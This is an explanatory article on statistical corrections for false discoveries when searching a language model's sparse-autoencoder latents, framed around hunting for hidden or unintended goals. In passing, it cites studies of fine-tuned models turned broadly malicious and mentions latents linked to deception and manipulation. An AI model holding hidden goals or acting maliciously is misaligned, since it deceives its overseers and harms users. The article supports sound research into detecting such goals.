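# Multiple-testing corrections for open-ended searches through a neural network's correlated features and directions

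## Why does a search through a network's features produce false discoveries?

A multiple-testing correction tightens the standard of evidence for a statistical result when it is one of many a researcher looked at. Researchers who study neural networks' internals need such corrections most when they search a trained model for something they cannot name in advance, such as a goal its developers never intended. They score a very large number of internal features against some behaviour and report the best matches. Some features will match by chance, and the more features the researchers score, the more chance matches there are and the more impressive the best of them looks.

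### Scoring everything

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. If the list has 4,096 entries, the activations for one token are a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction is any unit vector in that space. Projecting the activations onto it (multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products) gives a score for how far they point that way. Simple properties of a word, such as its part of speech, often lie along directions. Single entries of the list are harder to interpret, because one entry tends to respond to many unrelated concepts.

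Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network, to get around this difficulty. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. An encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, keeps the few largest and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then reconstructs the original activations as a weighted sum of directions, one per entry, and training minimizes the reconstruction error. Each entry, called a latent, has a value on every input (usually zero) and its own direction in activation space. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers read the texts on which it is most active, or ask a language model what those texts have in common.

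Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are particularly suited to searches where the researcher can't say in advance what concept she is looking for, because an SAE at least gives her a ready-made list of candidates. When she already knows the concept, such as whether a text mentions dogs, simpler methods have generally done better in large comparisons. A researcher who suspects that a model has a hidden goal, and has only its odd behaviour to go on, doesn't know which latent to test, so she scores them all.

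OpenAI researchers have published two searches that work roughly like this. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on bad advice. They ranked 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation on 44 prompts had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, adding the latent's direction to the activations to see whether the behaviour changed, and ended with 10 latents.

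Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, took one misaligned model and 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned completions to the same prompts. They estimated how much each latent pushed the model towards the misaligned completion. They then kept the top 100 latents from a sparse autoencoder that typically has 2 million, and checked those by steering.

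Studies use different scores to rank latents. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes practitioners who rank them by correlation with the behaviour, by the difference between two class means, or by a separate significance test for each latent. Whatever the score, someone then has to read the list. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), the researchers classified by hand the latents whose activation rose or fell most after fine-tuning. Most had to do with conversation structure, particular tokens or the layout of the prompt. A minority concerned jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation or refusal. The researchers used this classification to choose about 30 latents per model for steering. This seems a sensible way to choose candidates, but a person who reads a long list looking for anything that sounds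 like a motive will probably find something, even if the list is pure noise.

### A million latents and nothing to find

Suppose an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, behaved oddly on 1,000 prompts and normally on another 1,000. A researcher suspects that an unintended goal caused the odd behaviour but doesn't know which goal. She trains an SAE with 1,000,000 latents on one 4,096-dimensional layer and averages each latent's activation over the tokens of each prompt, which gives 2,000 values per latent. She then compares each latent's mean on the odd prompts with its mean on the normal ones, making a million comparisons in total.

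A null hypothesis is the claim that a latent or direction has no association, or no effect, of the kind tested. Here it is the claim that the latent's mean activation, across all the prompts she might have drawn, is the same whether or not the agent behaves oddly. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one she observed if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. With a valid test, a latent that has no association with the behaviour still gives p below 0.05 about one time in twenty.

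Chance enters through the sample of inputs, since the network is fixed and gives the same activations every time it receives the same prompt. Another researcher would have collected a different 2,000 prompts, and an idle latent that happened to be a little more active on the odd ones in this sample might be a little less active on the odd ones in the other. The label can vary too, because a language model draws its words partly at random. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used prompts to which the same model sometimes gave an aligned completion and sometimes a misaligned one.

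The training seed, which sets the random starting point for training, also matters if the claim is that models trained this way acquire such a latent, rather than only that this network has it. The uncertainty in that broader claim includes differences between training runs, which can't be measured by running more prompts through a single network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on the field's statistical weaknesses, classifies variance across seeds and datasets as estimation error, along with the failure to correct for multiple comparisons.

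Now suppose that none of the million latents has anything to do with the odd behaviour. This is the global null, the case in which every null hypothesis in the search is true. At p below 0.05 the researcher should expect

1,000,000 × 0.05 = 50,000

Suppose a researcher tests a million latents for a difference between two groups of prompts, and none of them really tracks goals. Any "goal latents" she finds are accidents of the sample. A stricter cutoff chosen by feel doesn't fix this, since about 1,000 latents will still have p-values below 0.001. Reporting only the best matches doesn't help either. The top 100 will typically all have p-values below about 0.0001, and if the latents were independent, the very best would have a p-value near one in a million. Its mean would differ between the two groups by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect that would look extremely well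 established to anyone who didn't know how many latents she tried.

The labels make matters worse because readers notice the matches whose descriptions sound like motives, such as deceiving, hoarding or escaping. If one latent in a thousand has such a description, about 50 of the 50,000 accidental matches will have one.

The figure of 50,000 is somewhat idealised, because it assumes that each latent is active often enough for its p-value to be calibrated. In the SAE that Wang and colleagues used, only 64 of the 2.1 million latents are active on any one token, so many might never be active in a sample of 2,000 prompts, and a latent that is always zero cannot show a difference. The problem remains even with far fewer usable latents. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) describes a researcher studying sentiment in an SAE with 32,000 latents, who may find hundreds that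 seem to track positive or negative reviews and have no way of knowing how many of them do. If none of the 32,000 tracked sentiment, about 1,600 would still be expected to pass a 5 per cent significance threshold by chance.

### What counts as an error rate

The family is the set of hypotheses over which a researcher wants to limit her errors, including those she tried and did not report. In the ranking step of the search by Wang and colleagues, the family has 2.1 million members rather than 1,000 or 10, because any of the 2.1 million could have ranked first. If the researcher in the example had first searched two other layers with SAEs of the same size and found nothing appealing, her family would have three million members. She could easily lose track of this number, and no reader could reconstruct it from her paper.

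R is the number of discoveries the researcher reports, and V is the number of those that are false. Statisticians use three quantities defined from R and V.

The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false discovery in the family of tests (V ≥ 1). Without a correction, it rises quickly with the number of tests. If the tests are independent and every null hypothesis is true, 14 tests at p below 0.05 give a 51 per cent chance of at least one false discovery (1 − 0.95^14), and 90 tests give a 99 per cent chance. With a million tests, a false discovery is practically certain.

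The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of reported discoveries that are false in one search, V / max(R, 1), where the maximum avoids division by zero when the researcher reports nothing. If 200 of the million latents really are associated with the odd behaviour and she catches every one, the other 999,800 still produce about 49,990 false discoveries at p below 0.05, so more than 99.6 per cent of her list is wrong. She can't compute this proportion, because she doesn't know which latents are really associated with the behaviour.

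The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of the false discovery proportion over hypothetical repetitions of the whole search, each with a fresh sample of prompts. A procedure can limit this average without identifying which discoveries are false, but the limit does not apply to any single list of discoveries. A method with an FDR of 10 per cent might return a list that is one-tenth false every time, or it might return a list with no false discoveries nine times out of ten and an entirely false list the tenth time.

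The false discovery rate, which is an average, is easy to confuse with the false discovery proportion in one search. Enkhbayar's mathematics correctly states the guarantee as a bound on the average, but Enkhbayar then suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". That is a claim about the proportion in one search, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

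When none of the associations is real (the global null), the FDR equals the FWER. Every discovery is then false, so the false discovery proportion is 1 if the researcher reports anything and 0 if she reports nothing, and its average is the probability that she reports something. This matters in a search for a hidden goal, because there may be no goal. In that case, a procedure that holds the FDR at 10 per cent will return an empty list at least nine times out of ten. When some of the associations are real, the FDR is never higher than the FWER and is often much lower. Researchers control the FDR instead because tolerating a few false entries lets them find more of the true ones.

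### The dead salmon and the random BERT

Neuroscientists met the same problem earlier. In a well-known demonstration, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon into a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. The scanner records a signal related to blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of tissue, or voxels, and the researchers tested each voxel for a change in signal while a photograph was on display. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed at p below 0.001, several of them clustered inside the brain cavity. None passed when the researchers controlled either the FDR or the FWER, even at a permitted error rate of 25 per cent.

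Chance alone would produce about eight such voxels on average (8,064 × 0.001), so 16 is more than expected but not wildly so. The analysis had smoothed the images, which makes neighbouring voxels correlated, and false positives that occur in clusters can easily exceed the average. If the subject had been alive, the cluster is presumably also what would have persuaded a reader that the result was real.

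The threshold of 0.001 was acceptable by the standards of the time. Bennett, Baird and colleagues followed the poster with a journal article, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They found that 193 of 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used a proper correction. Many researchers who reported uncorrected results relied on a strict-looking threshold together with a minimum cluster size. The article cites simulations in which one such combination, p below 0.005 and at least ten adjacent voxels, produced significant clusters from random noise almost every time. Such a cutoff is unreliable because it stays the same whether the scan has 15,000 voxels or 45,000. A full human scan has about 130,000 voxels, several times fewer than the number of latents in the example.

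*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately copies the dead salmon experiment, replacing the fish with a randomly initialised BERT. This language model has had no training, so it cannot have learned anything about sentiment. The researchers ran 300 IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, through the network and averaged the activations over each text. They then split each layer's activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and correlated each component with the label. Several components in various layers were significant at p below 0.05, which with 300 texts takes a correlation of only about 0.11.

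The researchers deliberately left out any correction to show what an uncorrected analysis returns. They call this the easy case and expect that a standard correction, such as Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg, would remove it. They don't report testing this, but the expectation seems safe for correlations this weak. The harder cases, in their view, are patterns that are too strong to be chance but also appear in a random network. These require a comparison with randomised networks instead of a correction.

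### Where a search through latents is harder

If every search resembled the salmon or the random BERT, the researcher could simply apply a correction from any statistics package. A search for an unnamed goal differs because the latents are correlated, the list of hypotheses may have no end, and the researcher often chooses the next test based on an earlier result.

The correlation follows partly from geometry. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and the example fits a million latents into it, about 244 per dimension, so many must overlap. Latents also correlate because some represent related concepts. Among the ten latents that Wang and colleagues ended up with, the four with the most similar directions all related to some form of sarcasm.

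Overlap between latents doesn't change the average of 50,000 false discoveries, because averages add up regardless of correlation, but it makes the count vary more from one sample of prompts to another. The count would almost always fall within about 500 of 50,000 if the latents were independent, but if they are strongly correlated, it could be a few thousand on one sample and several times 50,000 on another. The false discoveries also come in groups with similar labels, so four sarcasm latents responding to the same chance pattern in the sample can look like four separate pieces of evidence.

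If the researcher searches only one SAE with a million features, she can correct for a million tests. But she can also train another SAE with a different seed or size, or drop SAEs and look for whichever direction best separates the odd prompts from the normal ones. The layer has infinitely many directions, so it is no longer obvious what she should correct for.

A researcher will also look at her results as she goes. If the top-ranked latents seem to be about secrecy, she might write new prompts about secrecy, test neighbouring latents, try the next layer, and stop when the results look convincing. This is an adaptive search, in which the next hypothesis or test depends on earlier results, and most real investigations are adaptive to some degree. Counting only the tests she ran understates the problem, because if the first ranking had happened to suggest money instead of secrecy, she would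 have run different tests, and some of those would have come out significant too.

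## Does Bonferroni still work with a million correlated latents?

To keep the familywise error rate (FWER) at or below α over m tests with the Bonferroni correction, a researcher reports a latent only if its p-value is at most α/m. With α = 0.05 and a million latents, the cutoff is 5 × 10⁻⁸. This limit on the FWER holds however strongly the latents are correlated, provided that p-values that small are still accurate.

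### Why correlation doesn't matter

Suppose that m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. The researcher makes a false discovery if at least one of these m₀ has a p-value of α/m or less. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound), so

FWER = P(at least one true null hypothesis has p ≤ α/m)
≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α

Correlation affects how often false discoveries happen together. Bonferroni adds up the probabilities of a false discovery in each test, which counts those overlaps more than once, so the sum can overestimate the chance of at least one false discovery but never underestimate it. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* notes that, contrary to popular belief, Bonferroni assumes nothing about dependence.

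Sture Holm's step-down method uses the same argument but can reject slightly more hypotheses. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on. She stops at the first p-value above its cutoff and reports everything before it. This is safe because every rejection before the first false one is a real association. If m₀ of the null hypotheses are true, there are only m − m₀ real associations, so the cutoff at the first false rejection is at most α/m₀. An error therefore requires at least one of the m₀ true null hypotheses to have p ≤ α/m₀, and by the union bound the probability of that is at most α.

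*Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery* (2009) applies Bonferroni's and Holm's methods to strongly correlated patterns and notes that neither assumes anything about how the tests depend on each other. Holm's method never reports fewer discoveries than Bonferroni's, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni's. But Holm's method gains almost nothing in a search this large. After 200 discoveries, its cutoff has risen only from 5.000 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.001 × 10⁻⁸.

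### What a million tests cost

A latent's z-score is the difference between its two group means divided by the standard error of that difference, which is about 0.045 standard deviations with 1,000 odd and 1,000 normal prompts. Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests on power, effect size and sample size* (Lazzeroni and Ray, 2010) shows how the Bonferroni cutoff affects power for any test whose statistic is roughly normal. The table gives the paper's figures for an FWER of 0.05 and 80 per cent power. The row for 34 million tests and the last column follow from the same formula.

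| Number of tests | Cutoff for p | Cutoff for z (either sign) | Sample needed, relative to one test | Smallest detectable difference with 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.96 | 1 | 0.125 SD |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.56 | 3.7 | 0.24 SD |
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.45 | 5.1 | 0.28 SD |
| 34,000,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.05 | 6.1 | 0.31 SD |

If the researcher had named one latent in advance, she would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.125 standard deviations with her 2,000 prompts. When she searches a million latents, that chance falls to 0.4 per cent, and she needs about 10,000 prompts to raise it back to 80 per cent.

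Most of the increase in required sample size comes from the first few tests. Lazzeroni and Ray show that going from one test to ten requires a 70 per cent larger sample, while going from one million to ten million requires only 13 per cent more. The tail of the normal distribution falls so fast that a small increase in z makes up for a large increase in the number of tests. Researchers therefore have little excuse for leaving hypotheses out of the count. If she searched two other layers before this one, counting all three million latents raises the cutoff from 5.45 to 5.64 and the required sample by about 6 per cent.

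Geneticists have used the same threshold for years. *Priors, population sizes, and power in genome-wide hypothesis tests* explains that they usually assume about a million independent tests across the human genome, apply Bonferroni, and make up for the lost power by recruiting more people. Collecting more prompts is easier than recruiting more people, although collecting examples of a rare behaviour may not be.

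Published searches often use fewer inputs than the example. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ranked up to a million SAE latents by the difference between two group means, using at most 1,024 training examples. They built classifiers from the top latents and tested them on separate data, so they didn't need a correction. Someone who wanted to call a single top latent significant after such a search could expect to detect only differences of about 0.39 standard deviations or more, if the examples were split evenly between the groups.

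### P-values far into the tail

Software usually gets a p-value from an approximation, such as the normal distribution. An average needs many more values to be close to normal in the tails of its distribution than in the middle, and the cutoff for a million tests, 5 × 10⁻⁸, is very far into the tails. Fan, Hall and Yao, in *To how many simultaneous hypothesis tests can normal, Student's t or bootstrap calibration be applied?*, give an example from gene research, where a study may have only six measurements per gene. A t-statistic of 6.7 then has a p-value of about 0.001 according to Student's t distribution and about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ according to the normal distribution. The normal p-value easily passes the cutoff, but the Student's t p-value is about 20,000 times too large.

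Larger samples help, but skewed data can still cause trouble. Fan and colleagues show that for the mean of n values with skewness κ, the true probability of exceeding x is roughly the normal probability multiplied by

exp(−κx³ / (3√n))

Because of the x³ term, the error grows quickly as the cutoff x rises. Suppose a researcher uses 1,000 prompts to test whether a latent's activation changed after fine-tuning, and the changes have a skewness of 1. At a cutoff of 1.96, the two-sided normal p-value is off by less than half a per cent. At 5.45 it is nearly three times too small, and with a skewness of 2 it is about 15 times too small. These figures are rough, since the formula has its own error this far into the tail. A latent that is one on a single prompt in every 100 and zero on the rest has a skewness of nearly 10, which is too high for the formula to be reliable.

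The skewness largely cancels when a researcher compares two groups of equal size, as in the running example, but not when the odd behaviour is rare. Say she has 20 odd prompts and 1,980 normal ones, and a latent fires on three prompts, all of them odd. A z-test that pools the groups to estimate the spread gives z = 17, which easily passes the cutoff for a million tests. Estimating the spread separately in each group gives a z below 2. The exact two-sided p-value is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is suggestive but fails the cutoff.

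### Latents that can never pass

That exact p-value comes from Fisher's exact test, which uses only whether a latent fired on each prompt. Sugiyama, Llinares López and colleagues (2014), in *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction*, set out the calculation. They were looking for molecular fragments and other substructures that are more common in one class of graphs than in another, a search that often involves billions of hypotheses. Take a latent that fires on x of the 2,000 prompts in the running example. If firing has nothing to do with the behaviour, every set of x prompts is equally likely, so the probability that all x are odd is the number of ways to choose x prompts from the 1,000 odd ones divided by the number of ways to choose x from all 2,000:

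C(1000, x) / C(2000, x)

This is slightly less than 1/2ˣ, and a two-sided test doubles it. The result is the smallest p-value the latent can possibly reach:

- x = 10 gives 0.0019
- x = 25 gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁸
- x = 26 gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁸

A latent that fires only on odd prompts must therefore fire on at least 26 of them to pass, even if it tracks the hidden goal perfectly. If it also fires on one normal prompt, it needs 29 odd ones. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) gives the smallest attainable p-value for every possible count and shows that this minimum is symmetric, so a latent that is silent on 25 prompts or fewer can't pass either.

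SAEs have enough rare latents for this to matter. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied SAEs trained on a model that predicts protein structures. They note that a single latent often has too few activating examples to train a classifier, and they only considered latents that fired in at least ten proteins.

The statistician Tarone proposed a remedy in 1990. A latent that can't reach the cutoff can't produce a false discovery, so the researcher needn't count it. Dropping such latents loosens the cutoff, though, which may bring some of them back within reach, so she has to find a cutoff that is consistent with its own count. Let m(k) be the number of latents whose smallest attainable p-value is at most α/k. She takes the smallest k for which m(k) ≤ k and tests those m(k) latents at α/k. The union bound then gives

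FWER ≤ m(k) × α/k ≤ α

Suppose only 50,000 of the million latents fire on at least 21 prompts and don't fire on at least 21 others. The cutoff becomes 0.05/50,000 = 10⁻⁶, and a latent that fires only on odd prompts now has to fire on 21 of them, instead of 26, to pass.

The researcher can safely drop hypotheses after seeing the data because she looks only at how often each latent fires in total, never at which prompts are odd. *Identifying Higher-order Combinations of Binary Features* (2014) explains that filtering on these totals leaves the distribution of the test statistics under the null hypothesis unchanged. If she dropped latents because they fired equally often on odd and normal prompts, she would be using the association she wants to test, and the guarantee would fail.

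Fisher's test uses only whether a latent fires, not how strongly. Tarone's method can be extended to continuous features because it needs only a lower bound on the p-value that doesn't depend on the labels, and *Finding Statistically Significant Interactions between Continuous Features* (2017) derives one for combinations of such features. The rarest latents no longer add to the correction, but they remain untested, so a search that finds nothing is not evidence that they are unrelated to the behaviour. Testing them requires more prompts on which they fire.

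### Is Bonferroni too conservative?

Statisticians often call Bonferroni too conservative, meaning that it misses too many real effects. *CPMCGLM*, which describes software for choosing among many transformations of one variable, makes this criticism for highly correlated tests. The criticism is fair in that case because every test is a variation on the same comparison. But with a million independent latents, Bonferroni is barely conservative, since the true FWER is 4.9 per cent instead of 5.

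*Bound on FWER for correlated normal distribution* (Das and Bhandari, 2019) showed that when all tests have the same positive correlation ρ, Bonferroni's true FWER is at most α(1 − ρ) as the number of tests grows. *FWER Goes to Zero for Correlated Normal* (2021) proved that it approaches zero for any positive ρ. One can think of each test statistic as the sum of a part shared by all the tests and a part of its own. When the shared part is large, many latents pass at once. Correlation doesn't change the average number of false discoveries, so when they are concentrated in fewer searches, more searches have none.

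*Behaviour of FWER in Normal Distributions* (2021) reports that the FWER falls to zero slowly, getting close only at roughly 100 million hypotheses. For a million one-sided tests, direct calculation gives a true FWER of about 4 per cent when ρ = 0.1 and about 0.5 per cent when ρ = 0.5.

Despite the tenfold drop, adjusting for correlation would help surprisingly little. At ρ = 0.5, a researcher who knew the correlation exactly could lower her one-sided cutoff from 5.33 to about 4.6 and would need about a fifth fewer prompts. If the million latents were really 1,000 latents copied 1,000 times each, the right two-sided cutoff would be 4.06 instead of 5.45, and the smallest detectable difference would be 0.22 standard deviations instead of 0.28. Real latents overlap in a messier way than in either case. The effective number of tests is used to estimate how much that overlap should loosen the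 correction, but the possible gain looks modest.

Correlation doesn't make any particular latent harder to find either, because its cutoff is the same however correlated the latents are. *Optimal Weighted Tests for Replication Studies and the ‘Two‐Trials Rule’* reports simulations in which Bonferroni's power hardly changed even at a correlation of 0.75, both with equal cutoffs and with cutoffs weighted by hypothesis.

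Demanding no false discoveries at all can make a researcher miss many more real differences. Suppose that 200 of the million latents really differ between odd and normal prompts, each by 0.2 standard deviations. Bonferroni finds about 33 of them on average. At a cutoff of p = 10⁻⁵, the researcher would find about 104, along with about ten false positives.

She can also choose a standard in between. Fan and colleagues consider the probability of making at least k false discoveries, which is never more than the expected number of false discoveries divided by k. So if she wants at most a 5 per cent chance of ten or more false discoveries, she can multiply the Bonferroni cutoff by ten, and she would then find about 58 of the 200.

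Whether the strict standard is worth using depends on what the researcher will do with the list. Wang and colleagues checked their top latents by steering, and a search with that kind of follow-up can tolerate some false entries. The strict standard is worth using when a researcher plans to announce that a model has a hidden goal based on a single latent, because even one false entry could make that claim wrong.

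## How many independent tests do correlated latents amount to?

The effective number of tests is the number of independent tests that would give the same familywise error rate (FWER) as the correlated tests at a stated threshold. If a researcher tests each latent at level a, the chance that M independent tests produce no false discovery is (1 − a)^M. Setting this equal to 1 − FWER and solving for M gives

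M_eff = log(1 − FWER) / log(1 − a)

Halle, Djurovic and colleagues (2016), in *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled by methods based on...*, studied 1,000 neighbouring genetic markers, positions where people's DNA commonly differs. Many were correlated, because people inherit nearby stretches of DNA together. The team calculated that a per-test level of 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ held the FWER at 5 per cent, so the 1,000 tests amounted to about 702 independent tests. Bonferroni would have required a stricter level of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

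### The number depends on the threshold

The effective number isn't a fixed property of the latents, or even of their correlations. Suppose the test statistics of a million latents all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, and every null hypothesis is true. Direct calculation for one-sided tests gives:

| Per-test level | FWER | Effective number of tests (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 68% | 1,150 |
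| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 5% | 29,000 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.5% | 100,000 |

The effective number of tests rises as the cutoff gets stricter because correlated latents seldom reach extreme values together. When one of two latents with a correlation of 0.5 passes a cutoff of 0.05 by chance, the other also passes about 24 per cent of the time. At a cutoff of 5 × 10⁻⁸, the other passes only about 0.15 per cent of the time, so the two behave much more like separate tests. Exact copies always pass together, so if the million latents were 1,000 copies each of 1,000 distinct latents, they would amount to 1,000 tests at any cutoff.

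In practice, the effective number of tests sometimes depends only mildly on the threshold. If it were the same at every threshold, the smallest p-value in a search would follow a beta distribution whose first parameter is 1. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, estimated this parameter at 0.97 using DNA from 2,989 people in Britain. A formal test rejected a value of exactly 1, but they still considered the effective number a useful heuristic.

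Genetic markers correlate mostly with their neighbours, which makes it easier to estimate how many independent tests they amount to. Correlations among latents may be more widespread, because something as simple as prompt length could raise or lower thousands of them at once.

### Formulas from genetics

To estimate the effective number of tests quickly, without repeating the search on shuffled data, geneticists started from the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between every pair of markers. Halle and colleagues note that these are approximately the correlations between the test statistics, as long as the analysis doesn't adjust for other variables related to the markers.

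The formulas use the matrix's eigenvalues, which are the variances along its principal components. With m tests, the eigenvalues add up to m. If the tests are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1. If they are all copies of one test, one eigenvalue is m and the rest are zero.

Cheverud proposed a formula in 2001 that interpolates between these two extremes, and Nyholt (2004), in *A Simple Correction for Multiple Testing for Single-Nucleotide Polymorphisms in Linkage Disequilibrium*, adapted it. With Var(λ) as the variance of the eigenvalues, it is

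M_eff = 1 + (m − 1) × (1 − Var(λ)/m)

Take 1,000 tests that all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another. The largest eigenvalue is 500.5 and the other 999 are 0.5 each, so their variance is 250 and

M_eff = 1 + 999 × (1 − 250/1000) ≈ 750

We can calculate the exact number in this case because the tests are independent once the part they all share is fixed. For two-sided tests and an FWER of 5 per cent, it is about 316. Nyholt's formula gives 750, more than twice as many. Using 750 is safe, since the true FWER would be about 2.6 per cent, but the researcher would lose much of the power she hoped to gain.

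Three other formulas use the same eigenvalues differently. Li and Ji add up the fractional parts of all the eigenvalues, plus one for each eigenvalue of at least 1, so an eigenvalue of 2.3 counts as 1.3 tests. Galwey adds up the square roots of the eigenvalues, squares the total and divides by the sum of the eigenvalues. The simpleM method, from Gao, Starmer and Martin's *A multiple testing correction method for genetic association studies using correlated single nucleotide polymorphisms* (2008), counts how many of the largest eigenvalues are needed to account for 99.5 per cent of the variance.

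The table compares the formulas on the artificial example and on the 1,000 real markers. Halle and colleagues calculated the figures for the real markers.

| Method | 1,000 tests with correlation 0.5 | 1,000 real markers | True FWER on the real markers (target 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or numerical calculation | 316 | 702 | 5.0% |
| Cheverud and Nyholt | 750 | 994 | 3.5% |
| simpleM | 990 | 615 | 5.7% |
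| Li and Ji | 501 | 424 | 7.8% |
| Galwey | 531 | 397 | 8.3% |

All four formulas overestimate the number of independent tests in the artificial example, but three of them underestimate it on real DNA, so a researcher can't assume that any of those three is conservative.

### What the critics found

The formulas don't use the threshold, so they return the same number whatever FWER the researcher wants. Halle and colleagues also point out that the formulas don't depend on which statistical test the researcher uses. Conneely and Boehnke (2007), in *So Many Correlated Tests, So Little Time!*, similarly object that the correct adjustment depends on the joint distribution of the test statistics. They cite simulations by Salyakina and colleagues in which Nyholt's method, set to an error rate of 5 per cent, produced actual error rates from under 3 to over 7 per cent.

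Nyholt's formula also can't distinguish a few strong correlations from many weak ones, because the eigenvalue variance it uses equals m times the average squared correlation between tests. Halle and colleagues tried the formula on 1,000 tests in 100 unrelated groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.7 inside each group. It gave a total of 559 independent tests when they applied it to each group separately, and 996 when they applied it to all 1,000 tests at once. Their error rates imply that the right answer was a little under 800.

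With simpleM, the researcher must choose how much variance to account for, and nothing connects that choice to the FWER. *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* uses a similar count with a cutoff of 90 per cent. In the artificial example, that cutoff alone would reduce the estimate from 990 to 800.

The formulas sometimes work well. *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* reports that Li and Ji's formula agreed closely with simulations for tests that combine several genetic variants. A researcher could also check a formula against simulations on her own latents, but the simulations would give her the threshold directly, so she would no longer need the formula.

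Conneely and Boehnke calculate the chance of a false discovery directly from the joint normal distribution of the test statistics, without estimating an effective number of tests. Their method matched permutation tests almost perfectly in a tiny fraction of the time. But the software they used handles at most about 1,000 tests, which is far too few for an SAE.

### Why geneticists can share one threshold

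In 1996, Risch and Merikangas suggested the cutoff that genome-wide studies share, 5 × 10⁻⁸. They imagined testing 100,000 genes with five markers in each and two versions of every marker, which makes a million tests. Humans turned out to have far fewer genes, but the threshold stayed in use because later researchers arrived at nearly the same figure by other methods.

In 2005 the International HapMap Consortium, which catalogued common human genetic variation, used permutation tests in ten regions of the genome. It estimated 150 effective tests per 500,000 letters of DNA, or about 900,000 for the whole genome. Dudbridge and Gusnanto used sparser markers from across the genome. They randomly split 2,989 people into mock patients and controls 10,000 times and recorded the smallest p-values each time. Their 359,491 markers were equivalent to 227,838 independent tests. They then repeated the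 calculation with progressively fewer markers and extrapolated to an infinitely dense set, which gave about 693,000 tests and a significance threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.

*Estimation of the multiple testing burden for genomewide association studies of nearly all common variants* (2008) estimated the number of independent tests at one million for Europeans and two million for Africans, and found that it depended on the significance level. According to *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS* (Chen, Boehnke and colleagues, 2021), the genome-wide significance threshold became the standard because these estimates agreed and the threshold was widely used.

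These researchers can share a constant because they all study the same genome, and its correlations change little from one sample of a population to the next. When Dudbridge and Gusnanto analysed the two groups in their sample separately, they got 195,539 and 193,505 effective tests. Even in genetics, the constant doesn't fit every population. *Genome-Wide Association Studies in an Isolated Founder Population from the Pacific Island of Kosrae* calls 5 × 10⁻⁸ probably too strict for the islanders, whose DNA is correlated over longer stretches.

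An effective number of tests measured for one SAE, layer and set of prompts can't simply be reused for another, because latents have no equivalent of the shared genome. Training another SAE on the same layer produces a different list of latents with different overlaps, and moving to another layer changes the activations. Correlations between latents also depend on the prompts. A latent for Python code and one for error messages might rise and fall together across a mixture of programming questions and recipes, but be almost unrelated if every prompt contains Python.

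### A million latents, 2,000 prompts and 4,096 dimensions

The researcher in the running example can't get a reliable effective number from her own correlation matrix either. Her million latents form about 500 billion pairs, and each correlation estimated from 2,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.02 even when the true correlation is zero. The eigenvalues are a bigger problem. Halle and colleagues explain that a sample of n gives at most n − 1 eigenvalues above zero. With 2,000 prompts, at least 998,001 of her million eigenvalues will therefore be zero, however the latents are related.

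If all million latents were independent, simpleM and Galwey's formula could still return at most 1,999, and Li and Ji's would return about 3,000. If the researcher divided 0.05 by 1,999, she should expect about 25 false discoveries. Nyholt's formula would give about 999,500, which is nearly right, but it would give almost the same answer if the million consisted of 1,000 latents copied 1,000 times each.

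Geneticists who have more markers than people often divide the genome into blocks, estimate the number of independent tests in each, and add up the estimates. Halle and colleagues warn that with simpleM the total depends heavily on block size. Latents also lack a natural order, like that of markers along a chromosome, to suggest where to divide them.

The effective number of tests can exceed the layer's 4,096 dimensions. A million directions in that space can't all be independent, but the number of dimensions limits only how many eigenvalues can be above zero, not how many separate chances there are to pass a cutoff.

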